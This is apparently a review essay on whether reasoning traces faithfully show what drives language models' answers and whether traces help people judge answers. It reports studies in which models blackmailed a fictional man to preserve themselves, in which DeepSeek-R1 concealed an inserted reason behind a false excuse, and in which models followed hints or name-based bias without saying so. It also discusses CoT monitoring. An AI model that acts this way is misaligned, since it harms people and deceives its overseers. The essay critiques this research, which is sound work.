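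The forecaster had an advantage over the readers because it had trained on thousands of examples of the model's behaviour, and they had seen none. Some of its skill therefore came from this training and not from the trace. Levy and colleagues checked this with a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, by training some forecasters without the trace. For rerun consistency, the score was 0.57 with the question, trace and answer, and 0.32 without the trace, so the trace contained information about how consistently the model gives the same answer. For counterfactual sensitivity, the score was 0.72 with the trace and 0.71 without it. The paper describes the loss as substantial for both tasks, but these figures show a substantial loss only for rerun consistency.

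Forecasters also learn patterns that are rather specific to the kind of question they are trained on. When Levy and colleagues trained one on the mathematics problems and factual claims and tested it on the logic puzzles, its score for rerun consistency was 0.005, no better than chance. The score rose to 0.44 after brief further training on puzzles. A company could retrain a forecaster for each new kind of question, but a person who encounters a model in an unfamiliar situation cannot do this.

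A forecaster would help decide which answers a human should check, because it could flag those that the model would probably not repeat. It would not give the user a reason for flagging an answer, and it would miss the errors that the model makes every time.

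## Experiments that alter a trace to find what it does

Researchers run experiments to find out which sentences in a trace affected a model's answer. A program can learn to forecast the model's behaviour from its traces without showing this. In the experiments, researchers delete a sentence, insert one, or add something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then let the model continue and see what changes. One group has also asked people to guess the result by reading the trace.

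### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences of a trace influence later ones. They defined influence by deletion. The experimenter picks a target sentence and removes one earlier sentence, keeping everything else before the target. The model then writes the next sentence again. The target depends on the removed sentence if

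M(question, text before the target) ≉ M(question, same text without the earlier sentence)

where M is the sentence the model writes next and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers switched off the random choice of tokens, so the sentence could change only if the text before it had changed. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

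One problem asked how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". Another option, which restated the problem, including the 60 metres, seems a more obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, probably because the model could still read the length of a sprint in the question.

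Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they also saw how the target would begin if the right sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific education nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it.

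Agreement among participants was not a reliable sign that they were right either. At least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, and that sentence was correct on 10 (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Participants did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on those from Qwen3-32B (21%), where they would have scored higher by guessing. Each model's figure is based on only about 25 questions, so a few misleading ones could account for much of the difference.

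### What a deletion measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misread how models use their reasoning text. Their result directly supports the narrower claim that people can't tell which deletion will change the model's next sentence. That sentence may change more in wording than in reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model wrote "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." instead. The test counted this as a different sentence, although both are ways of working out a quarter of 16.

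In another problem, the model calculated the price of some glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the first words of the trace, "Okay, let's see," the model went straight on to the total. Perhaps such filler affects whether a model checks its work. But the model may also have been about equally likely to check or to finish, so that any small change would have altered what it did next.

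Switching off randomness makes these two possibilities hard to separate. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of checking its work and a 49% chance of finishing. With randomness off, it always takes the more likely option, so it checks. If a deletion reverses the two percentages, the model always finishes, and the test records a dependence even though each probability changed by only two percentage points. A deletion that lowered the chance of checking from 99% to 55% would have a much larger effect, but the test would miss it because the model would still always check.

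*Thought Anchors* (2025) addresses this by continuing the trace many times, as Du and colleagues did for the final answer, and measuring how much a sentence changes the probability that a later one appears. The change would be 2 percentage points in the first case above and 44 in the second.

Another difficulty is that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many interventions it took to keep an idea out, and measured its effect only in continuations that no longer contained it. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their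 absence had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them for the motive. Sentences that set out the plan had more effect.

Compared with the deletion test, this is better evidence that a plausible reading of a trace can be wrong, because it measures the effect on what the model finally does. But Macar and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the traces, so the study doesn't show how often people would misread them.

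Another reason for caution is that Levy and colleagues tested easy arithmetic. They chose school problems so that participants could follow the reasoning, and both models solved all 15. They also took their targets only from the first 20 sentences of each trace, where a model is often still restating the problem. If a model could answer without most of this text, each sentence has little need to build on earlier ones, and style may largely determine what comes next. Readers might see how sentences depend on each other much more easily in a long proof, where later steps need earlier results. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other subjects but have not tested this.

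### Whether a trace mentions what changed the answer

To test whether a trace shows what determined the answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added hints to the prompts they gave models. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or gave worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the hints. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%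 of the time.

These percentages cover only the answers that a hint changed. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the trace mentions it in 5 of those 20 cases, the rate is 25%. This doesn't mean three-quarters of all traces are unfaithful, because the test gives no information about the 80 answers that stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this loss of information.

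Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged hints that influenced them at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the influence of the user's opinion 54% of the time, but only 36% of the time when the hint was an earlier answer that the experimenter had written into the conversation as if the model had given it.

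The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a largely automated repetition of Anthropic's test, could not reproduce the original result for DeepSeek-R1. R1's traces appeared far more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the rate was close to the published one when the judge was the older Claude 3 Opus.

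The two judges disagreed, for example, about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, knowing she will die without it. R1 wrote several times in its trace that she was competent and that doctors should generally respect such a refusal, but it chose to seek a court-appointed guardian, the option the hint had marked as correct. The newer judge considered the trace faithful and the older one did not. Without an independent record of what had happened inside R1, the researchers could not say which judge was right.

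### Newer models

Anthropic had said in documents accompanying recent models that hint tests no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. Redwood Research tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed hints. The models followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and were more likely to acknowledge the wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

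That difference is partly an artefact. A right hint can only change an answer that the model first got wrong, and a model may get the question right on a second attempt without the hint. The researchers asked the original question several more times and dropped the cases in which a model got it right at least once. The difference fell to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. If this difference holds outside the test, people are more likely to find an influence mentioned in the trace when it has led the model to a wrong answer, which is when they most need to know about it.

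The newest GPT models, GPT-5.6, are a troubling exception because they followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. However, the researchers had only trace summaries for these models and for the newest Claude models, and the summaries may have left out mentions of hints that were in the original traces. Either way, someone who reads only the summary can't see that a hint influenced the answer, but these results don't show that the models have become less faithful.

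The answer can leave out even more than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a downloadable model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the traces. This is a real advantage, but the study searched for keywords, and a trace can mention a professor's opinion without indicating that it changed the answer.

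### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

A hint that the trace never mentions might change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to distinguish the two with a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They took 40 questions on which the model often followed a professor's wrong suggestion. For each, they picked a trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then placed the beginning of that trace after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish the trace 100 times.

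The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. That rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. They call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step.

The gradual rise is not conclusive, because any trace that argues for a wrong answer will lead a new run towards that answer once the run is given enough of it, whether or not a hint produced the trace. The word "wait", which often introduces a correction, provides more direct evidence. It appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

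If the account is right, it supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that a trace can leave out a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. But readers would see only ordinary-looking steps, each slightly more favourable to one answer than it would have been without the hint, and the trace would not explain why.

The same problem arises in decisions about people. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each CV to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Traces in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity as a reason, but they do include reasons that affect the decision. For instance, stating that a candidate was overqualified made rejection more likely. The name changed how often the model gave particular reasons, which helped explain the bias in its decisions. If a rejected applicant read that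 she was overqualified, that reason could have counted against her, but she would not know whether the model would have given it for someone with another name.

### Putting a reason into the trace

In the hint experiments, the influence comes from the question and may be missing from the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the influence into the trace itself. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a passage into the trace, written as if by the model, giving a reason to leave that item out. The "extreme" reason was hatred of humans. The "plausible" reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

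They collected 45,000 lists, a third of them without any insertion. They also asked the models why they had omitted the item and counted how often the models gave the inserted reason as their own.

| Model | Item included: no insertion | Item included: extreme reason | Item included: plausible reason | Reason disclosed: extreme | Reason disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
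| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The study's first finding is that the text of a trace can change the answer. Inserting a reason removed the item from most lists, so the models were not just explaining an answer they had already chosen. But this shows only that a trace can have such an effect, because the inserted passage told the model exactly what to omit, and the questions had no right answer that might have kept the model from following it. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the blackmail traces, the sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had a much larger one. Models apparently ignore or correct some insertions that don't fit, so experiments with handwritten text can also underestimate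 how much a trace matters.

The models also seldom gave the real reason afterwards. They disclosed extreme reasons 8% of the time on average, which is the basis for Hao and colleagues' statement that models conceal the influence in over 90% of cases. The average for plausible reasons was 40%, and Qwen3-235B disclosed them most of the time. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate may be too low. The paper states in one place that the researchers asked for an explanation only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked after all 30,000 insertions. If they asked every time, many of R1's replies were about items it had listed. Excluding those replies would raise its disclosure rate for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but would leave its rate for extreme reasons at about 7%.

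This second finding is about post-hoc explanations. The original trace did contain the reason, because the researchers had put it there. In two conversations that Hao and colleagues print in full, R1 had also been told that its reasoning was private and the user could not see it, which may have made it less likely to disclose the reason. Models are also trained to avoid hateful language, so they may be less likely to disclose an offensive reason than an ordinary one.

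In one of these conversations, R1 wrote a second trace before explaining why it had left Einstein out. That trace referred back to the hatred of humans, ruled out revealing it, and outlined a respectable excuse about the dates of Einstein's work. The answer contained only the excuse, but anyone who read the second trace would have known that the excuse was false. In the other conversation, the second trace described the omission as a deliberate provocation and outlined a defense of it, without stating that anything was being hidden, so reading it would have helped much less.

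### Tasks that require a trace

Most of these experiments used influences that a model can act on without writing anything down, such as a professor saying that the answer is A. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that traces may be far more informative when the model needs them. It compares the trace to a scratchpad. A person may not write down a simple sum but will need paper for a long one, and the paper will show most of the working.

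To test this, METR gave three models difficult mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. METR used problems whose answers were whole numbers, often large ones, because a model can easily guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a second attempt at 52 multiple-choice questions it had answered wrongly, got 16 right without a clue.) Some clues stated the number, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. METR also had each model try to work out the clues without a trace, to find out which clues required one.

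The result depended on the definition of faithfulness. Under the strict definition, the trace has to mention that the model used a clue, while under the relaxed one it only has to show every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the trace attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 and gives 23 as the answer. This trace fails the strict test because it doesn't mention the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the full calculation. METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model could not have used the clue without reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test. Under the strict definition, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

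A trace that the model needs will usually show the calculation, but may not show where the calculation came from. A reader could use it to check the arithmetic, but might not be able to tell whether the model solved the problem or found the answer in an email.

METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could tell from a trace that the model that wrote it had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of such traces and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which the traces often failed to mention. These figures may be too favourable, because the clues came with problems that the model could not solve, while the other traces came from problems that it could. o3 may have relied partly on the pattern of a correct answer following a failed attempt. False alarms would also be a problem if clue use were rare. If 100 traces in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would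 flag about 99 of them and about 376 of the others.

In a later experiment that supports the main point, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required a calculation, they chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint about as often as they chose that option with no hint, and at most 5 percentage points more often. Dhoot points out that this doesn't show the models were inclined to be faithful, since some of them may have been unable to work out the hint.

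METR's argument doesn't cover many of the decisions that people most want explained. METR expects traces to be uninformative about simple influences, such as a protected characteristic that a model takes into account when it reads a CV. A model can favour one name over another without using a scratchpad. METR's experiment was also artificial, because the models normally ignored many of the clues and had to be forcefully instructed to use them.

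### Traces that people can't read

A trace that a model needs may still make no sense to a person. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek-R1's traces were often illegible, and that many were complete gibberish. GPT-4o rated the legibility of R1's traces on difficult science questions, with higher scores for less legible text. The average score was 4.30, and 29% of the traces scored 7 or more.

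Most of this illegibility seems to have arisen because the company hosting R1 for the original experiment was running it incorrectly. Anyone can download R1, and various companies run it for paying customers. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the experiment with Jose's code but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. The proportion of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the model should have done worse without it.

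Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence did not support some of its conclusions. But he pointed out that a model may get some use out of text that nobody can read, even if it would do better with readable text. Jose ran 100 questions 100 times each and found very little overall relation between how legible a trace was and whether the answer was correct. These runs may have had the same fault, so they are weak evidence about a model that works properly.

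## Experiments in which people use traces to judge answers

Someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer may not need to know how the model reached it. Even if a trace leaves out a hint or misleads readers about which steps mattered, they could still notice a mistake in it and realize the answer is wrong. But the trace could also make a wrong answer more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers show people answers with and without the model's reasoning and test whether the reasoning helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

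### The calibration gap

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence in them. Participants saw post-hoc explanations of the answers and tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Their confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence did, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and its confidence averages 72%, while its readers' confidence averages 85%. The model is off by 2 points and the readers by 15, so the calibration gap is 13 points. The model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the participants' confidence did, a difference called the discrimination gap.

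Longer explanations made people overestimate the model more, although length is poor evidence of accuracy because a model can explain a wrong answer at any length. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, using less certain language when confidence was low. But this wording can give readers no more information than the model's confidence scores, which are far from perfect at identifying wrong answers.

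### Answer, trace or summary

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested reasoning traces with 559 Americans. Participants worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. Each problem had an AI chat beside it, which they had to consult at least once before answering. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw a full trace, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers picked problems so that the AI got five of the ten right, which gave participants good reason not to copy everything. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

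| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Summaries made no significant difference to scores and full traces lowered the average by 0.72 problems, although the researchers had predicted that both would improve scores. Both kinds of reasoning increased trust in the AI and made it more enjoyable to use.

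A participant who copied every answer would have scored five, so any points above that came from correcting the AI's mistakes. On average, the answer-only group must have corrected at least 1.18 of the AI's five wrong answers, the summary group at least 1.11, and the full-trace group at least 0.46. In their discussion, Fernandes and colleagues describe the full-trace group as performing at the AI's level, but it scored significantly higher by their own statistical test.

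All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, but only because it solved fewer problems. Participants' estimates had almost no relation to their scores in any group. Their confidence in individual answers was slightly more informative, with an AUROC of 0.59 in the answer-only and summary groups and 0.56 in the full-trace group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures measure how well people judged their own answers, which they had often taken from the AI.

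The drop in the full-trace group is hard to interpret because that group used a different model. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose raw traces are not available, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model whose traces are. Both models scored five on the chosen problems, but they may have written in different styles or made different kinds of mistakes. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer after the trace appeared, whereas the summary group saw the reasoning and the answer together. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the delay should have helped, because it gave participants time to form their own view. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the delay, the trace and the model.

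The comparison between answers alone and answers with summaries is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. Adding a summary raised trust by 0.22 points but left performance about the same, so more useful help does not explain the increase in trust.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy using an AI mistake the enjoyment for a sign that they are doing well. Participants who saw reasoning enjoyed the AI more, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. But the researchers did not manipulate enjoyment, and participants rated it after they had finished, so those who believed they had done well may have rated the AI more favourably as a result. The summary group also did not overestimate its scores significantly more than the answer-only group, so there is little extra overconfidence for enjoyment to explain.

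Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest why the reasoning did not help more. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the AI, and only 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the trace. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down". People who said they monitored their own thinking carefully when working with AI were slightly more likely to overestimate their scores.

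### Accepting more answers without judging them better

An explanation can make people accept more answers without helping them tell which are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A reader who sees only the answers accepts 70% of the right ones (42) and 50% of the wrong ones (20). With explanations, she accepts 85% of the right ones (51) and 65% of the wrong ones (26). The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, so by this measure she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

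But her judgements may look better. She judges correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table shows how many correct judgements she would make if the same percentages applied to models of different accuracy.

| Right answers out of 100 | Correct judgements without explanations | Correct judgements with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | 55 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 62 | 65 |

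The same effect on readers makes the explanations seem helpful if the model is usually right and harmful if it is usually wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, while the other four also saw, respectively, the raw trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, and arguments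 for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

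Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the two apart. Their figures do not support this for traces. Participants who saw traces accepted more of the right answers than those who saw only answers, and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones. The difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as with two-sided arguments.

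Post-hoc explanations fit the conclusion a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so they helped people in this sample tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided arguments were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones, each by about 7 points. They would therefore be the best choice where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

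All these differences are uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the 7-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. With traces, people accepted right answers nearly 15 points more often. That rise is about twice its standard error, but the calculation treats every judgement as independent, even though each participant made several. The experiment gives some reason to try two-sided arguments, but does not show that they work better than traces.

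Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc explanations, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the raw traces. The post-hoc explanations were rated highest even though they were not based on R1's reasoning. The researchers had told a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to explain why R1's answer was correct, without giving it access to how R1 had reached that answer.

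Participants judged answers more accurately when they said the raw trace had not helped. They accepted 36% of those answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they said the trace had helped. Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong. Such traces could still be useful. A confused trace may be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the question, which would give readers a good reason to doubt the answer. This comparison can't establish that, because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and those who had rejected an answer may have been less willing to call its trace helpful.

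### A flaw in the reasoning and a confident tone

People notice some flaws in reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 participants a model's answers to simple factual questions, along with reasoning that was either correct or contained a deliberate mistake. For example, one answer said that Miami is not on the American West Coast because it is in Florida. The flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California, then said it is on the Atlantic and still reached the right conclusion. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

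Participants accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The model's stated certainty had a slightly larger effect. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with a statement of certainty, 91% of those with no statement, and 84% of those with a statement of uncertainty. The researchers had added these statements equally often to correct and flawed reasoning, so they didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

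The experiment measures how people respond to flaws in reasoning, not how well they judge answers. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning was wrong, so a participant who rejected the answer because of the flaw would have made a mistake. Several participants said that a mismatch between reasoning and answer made them wary. Their wariness is sensible if mismatches are more common with wrong answers, but the maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues showed that a model can produce a correct answer after an invalid trace.

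Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it immediately, some after a short delay, and others only if they pressed a button. The timing did not significantly affect how much participants trusted the answers or how often they accepted them. This is weak evidence that the button in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment did not cause the full-trace group's low scores. However, Sun and colleagues had only 22 or 23 participants in each timing group and asked much easier questions. They also delayed the reasoning, whereas Fernandes and colleagues delayed the answer.

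Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Critical or Compliant?* that people may also assume the reasoning is correct because they find the answer acceptable. They studied this by altering the reasoning and tone of models that make moral judgements about scenes with pictures. If people do make this assumption, a trace is least likely to help them catch a wrong answer that matches what they already believe, because they have no reason to look for a mistake.

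### The formats people prefer

Developers could try to make traces easier to check by summarising them. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) collected ratings of how comprehensible R1's traces were. The raw traces averaged 3.46 and the summaries 4.55. But in Palod and colleagues' experiment, summaries did not improve people's discrimination between right and wrong answers more than raw traces did, and may have improved it less. If false starts and contradictions sometimes indicate a wrong answer, a summary may remove the passages that would have made a reader suspicious.

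Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 answer questions on arithmetic, logic and facts in each format, kept only the questions it got right every time, and planted an error in some of the reasoning. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, looked for the errors and later said which format they preferred. Reporting an error in correct reasoning counted as a false alarm.

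| Format | Preferred it overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

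A plan followed by a solution was the most popular format but among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best on both measures. A plan may make reasoning look orderly without making the steps easier to check. It also adds text in which readers may suspect a mistake, which could explain the higher rate of false alarms.

What people liked and what helped them differed less than Lim and colleagues suggest. Plain reasoning was nearly as popular as plans, and participants rated it highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it. More of them chose it than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect. The series of smaller problems was equally popular overall and helped participants locate nearly all the planted errors, although it produced the most false alarms.

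The samples were also small. Participants judged each format at most 50 times, across correct and flawed reasoning combined. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are probably 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, so three judgements could account for the difference. For the factual questions, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six formats, the template and the series of smaller problems. The mixture of errors in these two formats therefore differed from that in the other four.

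Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Each flawed text contained a single wrong calculation or false premise. When a model's reasoning starts from a wrong interpretation of the question, every later step may follow correctly from it. A reader would then have to check the reasoning against the question, because comparing the steps with each other wouldn't reveal the error.

Interactive displays have had more encouraging results. Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several with 125 people. Participants detected 85.6% of errors with the best display, compared with 73.5% with a standard step-by-step trace. Interactive displays may work better because they make it easier to examine one step at a time, whereas a written plan only rearranges the text. But detection rates must be considered alongside false-alarm rates, because someone who reports an error in every trace will detect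 all the real ones.

*ReTrace* (2025) describes a system that turns long traces into interactive diagrams. Users understood the reasoning more accurately with the diagrams than with the raw text, and found that this took less effort. This does not show that the diagrams would help them reject wrong answers, because people can understand an argument and still miss a false premise.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

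Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a justification helps readers judge an answer, which they call error verifiability. They first record whether a reader can judge each answer correctly without the justification. This divides the answers into four groups, because an answer may be right or wrong and the reader may have judged it correctly or incorrectly. They then measure how often readers judge correctly with the justification in each group, and average the four results:

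verifiability = (a + b + c + d) / 4

The score is the average of four success rates. For right answers, a is the rate when the reader had first accepted the answer and b is the rate when she had rejected it. For wrong answers, c is the rate when she had first rejected the answer and d is the rate when she had accepted it. A reader who accepts everything after reading the justifications is correct on all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so she scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. A reader who ignores the justifications and keeps her first judgements scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4, which is also 0.5. The score exceeds 0.5 only if the justifications correct mistaken judgements more often than they spoil correct ones. If readers simply trust the model, the score stays at 0.5 however accurate the model is.

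Zhu and colleagues first compared human readers with language models on 40 answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152, so the justifications gave them no measurable help. Three language models that judged without first working through the problems improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given justifications.

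The difference may have arisen because the students could already judge most answers by working on the problems, while the models had little basis for judging them until they saw a justification. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 47% of the time, and those who saw the trace did so 59% of the time. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% with only the answer and 64% with the trace. These subgroups were small, but the results suggest that a trace is most useful to people who understand it but could not have solved the problem themselves.

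In the rest of their study, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers. These models agreed only moderately with the students, so the results may not apply to people. Later training made two small models much more accurate but did not consistently improve verifiability. On school arithmetic, training one of them to produce responses that people prefer made some of its wrong answers harder to catch. Among wrong answers that readers had accepted at first, the share they caught with justifications fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so removed signs of the errors.

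Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability. This may be because accurate models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where readers also find errors harder to recognise, rather than because these models are more misleading. The measure partly accounts for this by separating answers that readers could judge unaided from those they could not, but questions within each group can still differ in difficulty.

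### What makes a justification informative

Part of a justification can help a reader judge an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse. Bayes' rule shows how much difference it should make:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(sign given a right answer) / P(sign given a wrong answer)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Its reasoning contains a contradiction for 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A reader who finds a contradiction should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.4, which gives 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. If she checks carefully and finds none, she should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, which gives 2.25, or about 69%. If the model claims to be certain equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the claim should not change her estimate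 of 60%.

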